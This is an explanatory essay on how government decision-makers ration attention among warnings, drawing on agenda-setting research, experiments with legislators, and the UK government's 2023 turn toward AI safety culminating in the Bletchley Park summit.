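# How AI risk warnings compete for attention among government decision-makers

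## How governments divide their attention among warnings

Governments receive far more warnings than they can examine. A warning is a claim, made to someone with power to act, that a harm is likely enough or grave enough to call for action now. Scientists, companies, intelligence agencies, charities and ordinary constituents send warnings on subjects from bank failures to bird flu. In the 2020s, governments also began to receive many warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). Some concern harms already under way, such as faked sexual images. Others concern loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an advanced AI system. Whatever their merit, these warnings compete with others for officials' attention. Political scientists study how officials choose among such claims, a process they call agenda setting, and most of what they know about it comes from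 older subjects than AI.

The agenda is the short list of problems that a government body is actively working on at one time. A warning can reach the agenda without changing anything outside that body, so it helps to separate four levels of response. Suppose an engineer writes to a transport ministry that the cables on a common type of bridge are corroding.

1. Officials notice the warning. An adviser reads the letter, understands it and mentions it to the minister.
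2. They put it on the agenda. The minister assigns staff to the cables and asks for news of them every week.
3. They answer with a process. A committee holds a hearing, the ministry appoints a task force, or the bridge operators sign a voluntary pledge to inspect.
4. They answer with a binding measure. The law now obliges operators to replace corroded cables or close the bridge.

Operators don't have to do anything until the fourth level, even if there seems to be a lot of activity at the third. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) similarly treats an idea as successful only when a government chooses it over competing ideas and formally adopts it.

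### Why attention is scarce

*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) argues that officials have plenty of information and that their difficult task is sorting through it. A car buyer has to look for facts and may have to pay for them, whereas interest groups give legislators information for free, because a group that stays quiet lets its rivals argue unopposed. The US Congress has also set up offices specifically to produce estimates and reports.

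Governments have little capacity to sort through warnings. A minister has a handful of advisers, who can each read only a few documents closely in a day. A committee has a limited number of hearing days, many of them reserved in advance for budgets and expiring laws. A president or prime minister can think hard about only one thing at a time. Governments partly get around this by delegating to specialised agencies and committees, which can handle hundreds of matters side by side. But a matter that needs a new law or a lot of money has to go back up to the same few people. Jones and Baumgartner counted 576 major laws among the more than 12,000 that Congress passed between 1948 and 1998, or about eleven major laws a year across all subjects.

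Whether a government acts on a warning depends on what else is going on, so the same evidence may bring action in a slack month and none in a crowded one. It also depends on salience, which is how prominent an issue is to the public or to officials compared with other issues. The salience of an issue often doesn't match its danger. Jones and Baumgartner point out that more Americans died on the roads in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than in the attacks themselves, yet hardly anyone would have moved counter-terrorism money into traffic safety. They attribute this to the great difficulty people have in comparing dangers of different kinds, not to stupidity. A government that takes up problems one after another seldom has to make such comparisons.

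### Neglect, then overshoot

The American political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner developed the best-known account of what happens at this bottleneck. They argue that governments tend to ignore a growing problem for long periods and then respond to it abruptly and strongly, a pattern they call disproportionate information processing.

Their starting point is an ideal official. Jones and Baumgartner, in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, imagine someone judging a threat from abroad with many imperfect indicators to hand. The sensible course is to give each indicator (I) a weight (w) for its reliability and relevance, add them into an index,

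index = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₖIₖ,

and change policy by an amount in proportion to the result.

Officials tend to focus on one or two indicators, often ones that fit a slogan or a party's position, and almost ignore the others. This does little harm as long as the watched and unwatched indicators move together. When they diverge, each decision is slightly wrong, and the errors accumulate because nobody is watching the indicators that would reveal them. Eventually a neglected indicator becomes impossible to ignore, and officials suddenly give it more weight than a balanced index would, while they begin to neglect something else.

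Institutions make the swings in government attention wider. Votes, vetoes, procedures and calendars create friction, which makes it harder for an institution to act. Without friction, the response R to a signal of strength S would be a straight line, R = bS, where b is a constant. A fixed amount of friction C gives R = bS − C, so weak signals get no response and the response to stronger ones still rises in a straight line. Jones and Baumgartner think neither equation is realistic, because friction changes with the strength of the signal. When the signal is weak, friction may be high enough to block most of the response. As the signal gets stronger, friction may fall, and some of those involved join in and push for more than the signal warrants. The response then stays near zero for a long stretch before curving sharply upward.

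The American accounting scandals of 2002 followed this course closely. The federal securities regulator had seen problems in company accounts and proposed remedies well before the energy company Enron collapsed, but with little effect. Even after the collapse, on 24 April 2002, the House of Representatives voted 222 to 205 against an attempt to strengthen its reform bill, and passed a weak one. In late June the telecoms company WorldCom disclosed its own accounting fraud, and share prices fell day after day. On 25 July the House accepted what was essentially the strong Senate version by 423 votes to 3. There had been no election since April, and the members, parties and rules were the same.

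Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, compare shifts in government attention to earthquakes. Friction holds two plates in place while pressure builds, and when they slip, the force comes from the built-up strain rather than a sudden extra push. They add that governments are slow to take up a new problem and slow to drop an old one that has shrunk, since by then it has an agency, a budget and people whose careers depend on it.

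### Many tiny changes and a few huge ones

Researchers can test the model by looking at how the sizes of yearly policy changes are distributed. Under the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent influences tends towards a bell curve if no single one dominates, even when the separate influences are distributed very differently. If governments adjusted policy to a balanced index, yearly policy changes would therefore also follow a bell curve, with many moderate changes and almost no extreme ones. If governments ignore most signals and overreact to a few, most changes should be close to zero and a few should be enormous, with fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would have.

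Jones and Baumgartner tested the reasoning by simulation. They used kurtosis, a measure of how strongly a distribution combines a tall centre with long tails; a bell curve scores 3. When five irregular indicators had equal weights, the resulting changes had a kurtosis of 2.94. When one indicator had a weight of 0.8 and the other four 0.05 each, kurtosis rose to 5.65. They then simulated friction over a million periods. Below a threshold, the system responded to only part of each signal, and the rest carried over to the next period, where it could grow or fade. With a high threshold and a 40% response below it, kurtosis was about 371. Without friction, it fell to 3.

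For real-world data, they used US federal spending, which has a long and consistent record. They sorted it into some 60 categories and calculated each category's yearly change after inflation. Many of the changes fell between a 4% cut and a 12% rise, but 75 were rises of more than 130%, and cuts of 25% were not unusual. Tom Korologos, a Republican lobbyist, had earlier described a similar pattern: "The things Congress does best are nothing and overreacting." The spending data had a sharper peak and fatter tails than their friction simulation, which fits their view that inattention and friction both contribute.

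Later work supports this result but also qualifies it. Epp and Baumgartner (2014), in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets*, extended the data to 3,831 yearly changes from 1947 to 2012. The budget changes had an L-kurtosis (a more stable version of the measure) of 0.621, compared with 0.123 for a bell curve. But many large changes did not last. Of 726 that they could follow for four years, 279 had shrunk by at least half by the end. They also cite a British study by Peter John and Shaun Bevan, in which about half of the abrupt policy changes either tidied up procedures or drew almost no public attention, so those changes can hardly be cases of officials noticing a neglected danger.

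Budgets may also jump because the problems they address change suddenly. *Explaining Punctuations* (Baumgartner and Epp, 2013) found 26 extreme changes in disaster relief, which responds to erratic events such as hurricanes. It found none in Social Security, the public pension scheme, because ageing is more predictable. Baumgartner and Epp tried to remove this effect by dropping the nine categories with the most short-lived jumps, but L-kurtosis only fell to 0.560, so erratic events are not the main explanation. New leaders are not the main explanation either, since 10.1% of changes in a president's first budget were extreme, compared with 10.0% in later budgets.

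The main weakness of budget data is that they show what governments spent, but not which warnings reached them or who read them. Baumgartner and Epp acknowledged that they knew of no studies of the indicators officials use, and called this probably the biggest gap in the field. Researchers therefore infer neglect from patterns in spending. The inference is a good one, and experiments have since examined the question by studying politicians directly.

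If friction matters, responses should also grow jumpier as they become more binding. Baumgartner and colleagues looked for this pattern in the United States, Denmark and Belgium. In the American data, L-kurtosis was 0.21 for bills introduced in the House, 0.33 for House hearings and 0.48 for spending by category. But laws scored only 0.25, below House hearings. Spending is clearly harder to change than what the House discusses, but laws don't fit the expected order, perhaps because a count of laws gives a trivial act the same weight as a major one.

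### Problems, proposals and politics

Pressure and friction help explain why a response comes suddenly, but they explain little about which response it will be. The usual guide to that is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), in which the American political scientist John Kingdon described three streams of activity. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) summarizes them clearly. In the problem stream, people argue about which conditions deserve government action. In the proposal stream, specialists keep ideas in circulation for years and drop those that look unworkable, too expensive or offensive to prevailing values. The politics stream includes the public mood, interest group campaigns and who is in office.

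Problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, and somebody usually has to join them. In a passage quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, Kingdon wrote that those who miss a window have to wait for the next. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis stress that the framework is meant for situations where people can think about the same problem in more than one way. It therefore matters which aspect of an issue a message puts first, known as its frame. A warning about AI may lead with safety, jobs or competition with China, and each will interest a different minister.

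A policy window favours proposals that are already drafted, even if they don't address the problem that opened it. The first law to benefit from the Enron scandal was about campaign finance. Bills to restrict large donations to political parties had been before Congress for years. Nobody had shown that such donations were connected to Enron's false accounts, but legislators wanted to be seen acting against corruption, and a bill was ready. The House passed it by 240 to 189 on 14 February 2002, five months before it accepted strong rules on accounting.

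Kingdon's scheme is too easy to apply in hindsight, because anyone can infer from a law's passage that the window was open. The streams are more useful for identifying what was missing when nothing happened than for forecasting.

Windows often open after a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem. It reaches the public and officials at nearly the same moment, and officials have to explain themselves at once. A routine report, by contrast, appears on schedule, changes a known figure slightly, and reaches specialists who mostly expected it. A focusing event need not contain much new information. The photographs of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, for example, drew attention to facts that were already in the files. Jones and Baumgartner note that before the photographs came out, policymakers already had plenty of signs of trouble there and had treated them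 as irrelevant.

Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. The size of the effect depends on the kind of event and on whether organised groups are ready to use it or play it down. Kingdon also counted symbols and policymakers' personal experiences as focusing events, a definition that Birkland (2018) considers too broad. The narrower definition is more useful because almost any successful campaign has a symbol.

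People who worry about AI use the term "warning shot" for an AI incident or demonstration, short of catastrophe, that others take as evidence of a larger danger. US officials had few of these to consider in the early years. Schiff read 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020 and found that the events and figures they cited overwhelmingly concerned economic gain and rivalry with other countries. The documents often mentioned social and ethical harms in statements of principle, but seldom supported them with an event or a figure. A deeper difficulty is that some dangers produce no small incidents before a large one, so there is no early event to show officials.

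### An office that can study three warnings in thirty

A hypothetical example shows how neglect and lurching can come from people who do their jobs well. An office receives 30 warnings a month and has 60 staff hours to study them. Understanding one properly takes 20 hours, so the office can study three. A clerk skims all 30, scores each from 0 to 100 for seriousness, and passes on those that score at least 80, usually three a month.

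One warning concerns a risk that grows steadily. Its score is 20 in the first month and rises by 5 points each month. The table compares the hours it gets with the hours it would get if the office divided its 60 hours among all 30 warnings in proportion to their scores, which average 40.

| Month | Score | Hours with the threshold | Hours in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 2 |
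| 9 | 60 | 0 | 3 |
| 12 | 75 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 13 | 80 | 20 | 4 |

The office spends no time on the risk for a year, then gives it 20 hours, a third of the total. If every 5 points of growth called for one unit of preventive work, the office now has twelve units to do at once. Much of this effort is overdue work, though it looks like panic to an outsider. The office starts to overreact later, if it still spends 20 hours on the now-famous risk after clearing the backlog and so crowds out the next slow-growing risk.

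When the office picks up a risk depends partly on luck. In a quiet month, a score of 60 might be enough for third place, and the office would pick up the risk in month 9. During a crisis, third place might require a score of 95, and the office would not pick up the risk until month 16.

The proportional office would not solve the problem. It would spend an average of two hours on each warning but needs twenty to understand one, so it would understand none of them. A threshold is a reasonable way to run a small office. If the clerk made a mistake, it was scoring each month without looking at earlier scores. Noting that this score had risen six times in a row would have taken a minute, and by month 7 the clerk could have estimated when the risk would reach 80.

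### When most warnings are wrong

The second invented example is about a single source with a good record. In any month, there is a 1% chance of a certain disaster. The source warns of 90% of the disasters that are really coming. It also gives false alarms, meaning warnings of a harm that would not have occurred even without action, in 10% of the months when no disaster is coming. When the source gives a warning, the chance that the disaster is really coming is about 8%.

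Most people guess something near 90%. Take 1,000 months. Ten of them hold a disaster, and the source warns of nine. Of the 990 quiet months, 99 bring an alarm anyway. That makes 108 warnings, of which 9 are right:

9 ÷ (9 + 99) = 0.083, or about 8%.

The source is reasonably good, since a warning from it raises the chance of disaster from 1% to 8%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.1%. But disasters are so rare that even with a modest rate of false alarms, false warnings far outnumber true ones. An official who has heard eleven warnings that came to nothing should expect that record even from a competent source.

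Whether an official should act on a warning that has a one-in-twelve chance of being correct depends on the stakes. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and completely prevents the harm. If the disaster would do $50 million of damage, the expected loss after a warning is about $4 million, so the official is right to do nothing. Acting on all 108 warnings, nine of them correct, would cost $1,080 million and save $450 million. If the disaster would do $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is about $83 million. Acting on every warning still costs $1,080 million but saves $9 billion, even though eleven in twelve precautions are wasted. Part of what conflict researchers call the warning-response gap, between receiving a credible warning and taking preventive action, may be reasonable inaction of the kind in the first example.

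After a warning from this source, the precaution is worth taking if the harm would be more than twelve times the cost of the precaution. Before the official hears from the source, when the chance of harm is 1%, the threshold is a hundred times the cost. The warning should therefore change the official's decision only for harms between these two thresholds. Below twelve times the cost, the official should ignore the warning, and above a hundred, the precaution was already worth taking. For those larger harms, the source's silence is useful because it lowers the chance to about 0.1%, so the official can reasonably skip the precaution unless the harm is more than about 890 times its cost.

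A government can improve on a plain yes or no by choosing a smaller response or finding a second source. An 8% chance may not justify closing every bridge, but it easily justifies a week of inspections, which is a good argument for the third level of response as long as it leads to further action. If a second source with the same record independently gives the alarm too, the chance rises from 8% to 45%. This increase depends on the sources being independent, and ten experts who have read the same paper are closer to one source than to ten.

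Nobody knows the equivalents of the 1%, 90% and 10% for a disaster that has never happened. Much of the dispute over the gravest AI warnings is about these inputs, so the arithmetic cannot resolve it. By the same arithmetic, a large enough harm justifies action at almost any probability. Senders who want a hearing therefore have a motive to describe the harm as large, and officials who know this have a reason to discount the description. The office with 60 hours might find that all 30 of its warnings describe harms large enough to justify action, but it would still have time to study only three.

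## Experiments on what legislators notice

An office that can study only three warnings in thirty has to choose them at a glance. Political scientists have tested what legislators notice by sending them messages that differ in only one respect and comparing the responses. The researchers assign the versions at random, so the groups receiving them should otherwise be alike, and they can attribute a clear difference in responses to the message.

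### Emails about AI to 7,300 offices

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports one of the larger experiments, which was about AI. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and a control email only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each of the three types came in two frames, one about economic and technological competition and one about social and ethical effects. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar that December, or attended it.

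Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control message, and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff call the two equally effective because the difference is so small. The ethical and economic frames were also equally effective, among both Republicans and Democrats. Both results surprised Schiff and Schiff, since people in AI policy value technical expertise highly and official discussion had mostly presented AI as a tool of innovation.

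The two percentages are increases relative to the control group, so we can't tell from them how many offices responded. A 34% rise could take 20 offices in a thousand to about 27, or 300 to about 400. The American response was probably in the hundreds per thousand, because Danish researchers who ran a similar experiment got clicks from about 25% of recipients and described that rate as on a par with the American one. Part of the increase may also have occurred because a story or a fact sheet gives readers something specific to open, unlike a link to an organisation's website.

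A click shows that someone in the office, quite possibly an assistant, thought the message worth a few more seconds. This is the first level of response, where a warning is barely noticed. The person may have closed the page at once, or read it all and disagreed. Attending a webinar takes more commitment, but Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged whether it attended or clicked once. They did not measure bills or votes.

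Some evidence suggests that a story can attract attention but fail to persuade. *When Tried and True Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, a 2021 paper on messages to state legislators about public investment in childcare, reports that stories sometimes reduced legislators' support for that investment.

The legislators in *When Tried and True Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021) were judging a spending proposal, which is more likely to meet opposition than an offer of background reading.

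The AI emails were also milder than most warnings. They offered information and a webinar, and neither frame concerned loss of control or any other catastrophe, so they don't show how a legislator would respond to a message about human extinction. The politics of AI may have changed too. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators, describes early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and asks whether that will last.

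Legislatures with full-time staff and ample resources engaged more with the emails than those that meet for only about a month a year. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in this, because the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most. Offices in states that had not yet passed an AI law were also more likely to respond. If inexperience was the reason, the same emails would get fewer responses now that more states have passed one.

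### The same news by newspaper and by email

Sevenans, in *How Mass Media Attract Political Elites' Attention*, tested whether politicians' interest in the same information depends on whether it comes in a newspaper article or a personal email. Between March and August 2015, 410 members of parliament, ministers and party leaders in Belgium, Canada and Israel answered a survey on a laptop. Each saw three invented subject lines, on housing, education and gender diversity. The survey randomly presented each one as a newspaper article or a personal email. Both versions named the same expert body as the source, to keep the email from looking less credible. The politicians then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to look at the full text.

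The average rating was 6.01, and the newspaper version scored 0.59 points higher than the email. The gap was 0.54 in Belgium, 0.85 in Canada and only 0.04 in Israel, but the sample was too small to establish that the effect differed between countries. Neither age nor belonging to a governing party made a detectable difference to the effect. The topic mattered more than the route, because politicians lowered their ratings for the item on gender diversity by more than they raised them for the newspaper version.

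Politicians may favour the newspaper because they assume voters have read it, or because they expect rivals to use it against them. Sevenans could not separate these motives. The experiment also recorded what politicians said they would do, which is weaker evidence than a click, and it covered only one kind of newspaper. Still, politicians receive dozens of messages a day, and in an office with a cut-off, half a point may lift a message from just below it to above it.

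A companion experiment in the same three countries varied the frame of short news items. Politicians paid more attention to conflict when it was between political actors, and to blame when it fell on political actors. Members of opposition parties also preferred conflict to consensus, but members of governing parties did not. This experiment also measured stated intentions. If the results hold for AI, a quarrel between two ministers over a model's safety would attract more attention than the same quarrel between two scientists, even though the scientists would probably know more about the danger.

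### What Danish candidates chose to open

On 15 October 2021, a month before Denmark's local elections, Danish political scientists emailed 6,281 candidates from ten parties and recorded their clicks. Each email offered a short report on climate change or public schools in the candidate's region, covering either citizens' attitudes, the parties' positions, media coverage or statistics. Local candidates in Denmark have no staff to handle their email, so the clicks almost certainly came from the candidates themselves.

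The researchers had predicted that candidates would be most interested in learning about their rivals, but candidates slightly preferred statistics and public opinion. About a quarter of all candidates clicked.

| Report offered | All candidates who clicked | Sitting councillors who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 26.9% | 28.9% |
| Public opinion | 26.5% | 26.0% |
| Rival parties | 24.4% | 21.0% |
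| Media coverage | 23.2% | 18.9% |

Among all candidates, the 3.7-percentage-point gap between statistics and media coverage was larger than chance would readily explain, but the gap between statistics and rival parties was not. Sitting councillors had stronger preferences, with ten points between the top and bottom of the list. In interviews afterwards, candidates said they often hear of a problem from citizens and then check the figures to see whether it is real.

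The emails came from university researchers, which may have made the statistics more attractive, although none of the 18 interviewees gave that as a reason for clicking. Only 8.4% of those offered statistics asked to download the report, less than a third of the number who had clicked. Download rates did not differ reliably between the four versions.

The Danish result is consistent with the experiment with newspapers and emails, since politicians can give more weight to a fact because it is in the news and still have little wish to read a survey of news coverage. Sevenans used the newspaper to deliver news, whereas the Danish report described how much newspapers had written about a subject. A councillor who reads the papers already has a fair idea of that.

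### When coverage becomes a storm

These experiments concern single messages, but real news tends to arrive in bursts. In *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) examined whether Congress responds more strongly to each story during a burst. Their observational study compared 31,034 front-page stories in the *New York Times* with 15,435 congressional hearings between 1996 and 2006, sorted by topic and month. Because they measured both the incoming information and the response, they could test the theory of disproportionate information processing more directly than budget studies can.

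They used a definition of a media storm with three conditions:

- Coverage of a subject rises by at least 150% from one week to the next.
- The subject takes up at least 20% of the front-page agenda.
- The surge lasts at least a week.

Sixty-one storms in the period concerned domestic American events, including the Columbine school shooting, Hurricane Katrina and the Enron scandal. Walgrave and colleagues admit that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and did not test others.

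They then estimated what share of each month's hearings dealt with a given topic. Let M be the topic's average share of front-page stories over the previous three months, in per cent, and let S be the number of those months with a storm on the topic, from 0 to 3. The part of their equation that concerns the media is

share of hearings = … + 0.26M + 0.134MS − 2.40S.

The omitted terms control for the topic's usual level of hearings, the number of hearings a month and a year earlier, public concern, and how much a few subjects dominated the news.

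Without a media storm, a one-point increase in an issue's percentage share of coverage is associated with a 0.26-point increase in its share of hearings. The increase is 0.39 points after one month with a storm and 0.53 after two, about double the increase without a storm. Congress held about 117 hearings a month in this period, so ten extra points of coverage would be associated with about three more hearings without a storm and four or five more after one month with a storm. Jones and Baumgartner's theory predicts this upward bend.

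The last term in the equation, −2.40S, lowers the number of hearings predicted during a storm. As a result, a storm adds hearings beyond those expected from the amount of coverage only if coverage averages more than about 18% of the front page over the three months. Below that level, the equation predicts fewer hearings for a storm than for the same amount of steady coverage. This may be a quirk of the data, since storms and heavy coverage usually occur together and their effects are hard to separate. When Walgrave and colleagues analysed stormy and calm periods separately, the effect of a point of coverage was 0.68 in storms and 0.20 otherwise, but the difference was only marginally significant. The evidence for an extra storm effect is weaker than the evidence that coverage and hearings rise together, which is solid.

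The study also doesn't show that newspapers cause hearings by themselves. Hurricane Katrina would have led to hearings regardless of what the *New York Times* put on its front page, and Walgrave and colleagues treat coverage as a source of information about events, not as an independent force. They also found that the press and Congress influenced each other, though the press had the stronger effect. They suggest that the press made more difference in the case of Terri Schiavo, a patient whose feeding tube was the subject of a court battle. They think Congress would probably have held no hearings on her case without the media storm. The full model accounts for only about 5% of the variation over time within a topic, so it leaves out most of what moves a committee from month to month.

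### Public talk about AI and talk in Congress

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined whether public discussion had a similar effect on Congress in the early years of AI policy. It compared 4.9 million public Twitter messages that used the hashtag #AI with 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from January 2017 to December 2019.

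In a week when public messages rose by one standard deviation, a typical fluctuation, members of Congress posted about 1.49 more messages on AI, a 22% increase over their weekly average of 6.66. A similar rise in press coverage went with 0.87 more congressional messages, or 13%. The reverse link was weak, with public messages rising by only 2.4% when Congress posted more.

When the public talked about innovation and the economy, congressional messages on that theme rose by 20%. The link was close to zero for competition with other countries. The estimate for ethics was 13%, but it was not statistically significant. Schiff concludes that members of Congress may listen to the public only on AI's economic side. That is persuasive for competition but less so for ethics. Members posted just 413 messages on ethics in three years, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

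During these years, ethics grew from almost nothing to about half of Congress's messages on AI, while its share of the public's posts rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. A surge of public posts apparently did not draw members of Congress to the subject. People who post with the hashtag #AI are not typical of the public, and an outside event could have prompted both groups to post in the same week. Schiff therefore cautions against reading the results as cause and effect.

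*Bottom Up?* used more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021 to track the issues state legislators discussed. The legislators seem to have responded both to people in their own states and to national politicians, according to CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), and politically engaged partisans in their own states had the stronger influence. A warning that interests neither group is likely to get little attention from state legislators.

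### Fifteen minutes with a legislator

In 1971 the Texas House of Representatives unanimously commended Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for his "unconventional techniques involving population control". The resolution's sponsor meant it as a prank on his colleagues. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) uses the episode to ask whether legislators would take different positions if they knew more about the bills in front of them.

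In 2015, Zelizer joined the staff of a veterans' caucus in an unnamed state legislature and prepared briefings on 16 bills about military veterans. Each of 76 legislators received briefings on four of the bills, chosen at random. This allowed a comparison between 304 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and 912 without. Each meeting took about 15 minutes and included a one-page summary of each bill's purpose, cost and effect on existing law. The caucus endorsed none of the bills. All 76 legislators agreed to meet, and 74 did so in person.

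The outcome was cosponsorship, in which a legislator publicly signs on to a colleague's bill. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of those they were not. The difference of 5.4 percentage points is about one extra cosponsor for every 20 briefings, or for every five meetings, since each meeting covered four bills.

Briefings could also make legislators less likely to support a bill. One bill contained a serious drafting error, and legislators who had heard about it in a briefing were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor the bill than the others, 78% of whom did, and 17 points less likely to vote for it. The sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, but the briefed legislators apparently remained wary. These figures are rough, because they come from one bill and only about a quarter of the 76 legislators were briefed on it.

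Legislators in this state shared offices, and in 2016 Zelizer returned to test whether a briefing also affected the attendee's office mates. In an interview with Grossmann (2022), in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, he put the effect on office mates at about 60% of the effect on the attendee. In the same programme, the political scientist Christian Fong described a similar pattern in Congress. When a member joined a committee mid-session, colleagues who had often cosponsored that member's bills voted with the member about four more times over the session. Someone with a warning can thus reach legislators indirectly, through a colleague they trust.

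The conditions were unusually favourable. Veterans' bills are popular and seldom divide the parties, and the caucus was a trusted source. The legislature had abolished its joint committee on veterans, which left members short of information. The state had 579 registered lobbyists working for 737 groups, none of which represented veterans. Zelizer was therefore briefing people who had heard little about the subject from anyone else. A warning about AI usually has to compete with different advice from companies, campaigners and other officials. Campaigners later used the same one-to-one approach with members of the UK Parliament, on a far more contested subject.

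### From an opened message to a law

Legislators may open a message without holding a hearing, or hold a hearing without changing their position. The emails to American offices and Danish candidates led people to open something, while the survey in Belgium, Canada and Israel recorded only an intention to do so. A 34% rise in clicks cannot be used to estimate how many laws would follow, because no one has measured how often clicks lead to laws.

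A hearing means a committee has put a subject on its agenda and responded with a process, which is the third level. It is also one of the easier things a legislature can do. A member has to persuade the committee's chair and find a date, and nobody outside the room has to change anything afterwards. Walgrave and colleagues expect bills and budgets to respond even more unevenly than hearings because they involve more friction, but the study did not test this.

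Of all the studies, Zelizer's experiment comes closest to policy because it covers public commitments and, for one bill, votes. Even so, only six of the 16 bills reached the floor. One bill that did not become law would have stopped military training courses from using up students' scholarship entitlement. Hardly anyone had a reason to oppose it, but it probably failed because it would have cost the state more than $200,000 a year, which a briefing could not change.

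Binding measures are also hard to study by experiment. A researcher can send thousands of emails in a morning, but major laws are rare, and no one can assign them at random. To learn why some warnings lead to laws, researchers have to follow individual warnings through specific governments.

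## The 2023 warning of extinction and the Bletchley summit

In late April 2023, the British government was presenting AI mainly as a source of economic growth. Six weeks later, it invited other countries to a summit on AI's dangers. In between, hundreds of scientists and technology executives signed a public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. Ministers had begun to change course before the statement came out, even though the summit looks like a direct response to it.

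### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none of the leading developers agreed.

That same month, the UK government published a white paper calling for light regulation that would attract AI companies. It briefly described existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, as high in impact but low in probability. Ministers also announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and on 24 April they gave it £100 million. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* said the money would go on infrastructure and on AI for public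 services. It mentioned safety often, but alongside productivity, GDP and Britain's future as a "science and technology superpower".

In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies modern AI, left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers. On 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the joint statement the UK government published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023).

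Six days later, on 30 May, an American charity called the Center for AI Safety published the statement on extinction. Its single sentence said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the three chief executives Sunak had just met. The signatories did not ask governments for any particular measure. The next day, Hayward (2023) reported in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* that more than 350 people had signed and that the government still favoured light-touch regulation.

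Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, while in Washington to meet President Joe Biden. Later that month he chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. Hogarth had warned in April that a race to build "God-like AI" could destroy humanity. On 7 September the government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

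On 26 October, Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new models. Four days later, Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The Bletchley Declaration, a political commitment to cooperate on AI risks, had 29 signatories, including China, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). Governments also commissioned a scientific review, which became the International AI Safety Report. Leading AI companies agreed to give governments more access to their models, though Perrigo (2023) noted in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* that they gave few details. The summit did not aim to produce binding regulation,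 according to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*.

### What moved the British government

Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that the UK changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. In this account, the release of ChatGPT and similar models set off the fears of extinction that led to the change. If so, it is hard to say how much either ChatGPT or the warnings would have affected policy without the other.

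The dates help a little to separate the effects of ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction warning. By 24 April, ChatGPT had been public for nearly five months and the letter asking for a pause for a month, yet the government was still mainly promoting AI. ChatGPT had put AI on the agenda without making extinction a reason to act. An official statement then mentioned existential threats on 24 May, so Sunak was already discussing them with AI companies when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence warning.

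The government funded the taskforce five weeks before the extinction statement, so the funding was not a response to it, but the taskforce's purpose later changed. In April, ministers meant the £100 million for infrastructure and public services. In October, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, presented the same money as more funding for AI safety than any other country had provided.

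There is better evidence that the statement affected the summit. The UK government's press release of 7 June, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, refers near the top to the experts who had issued a warning "last week". But it also mentions Sunak's meeting with the three chief executives and the G7 summit in May, where leaders had favoured a shared approach to AI. The release came eight days after the statement, which is a short time to conceive a global summit and raise it with Washington, so the idea may well have been older than the statement, which would then have served as a convenient public justification.

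*Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* (Hayward, 13 June 2023) linked the government's tougher line to both apocalyptic warnings from scientists and public panic about ChatGPT. *Governance fix?* (Ulnicane) treats the launch of ChatGPT as the starting point for both the G7 and British initiatives. The G7 had taken up the subject before the extinction statement was published on 30 May, so some international process would probably have followed ChatGPT without it. The statement more likely influenced what the British summit was about, and perhaps when Sunak announced it.

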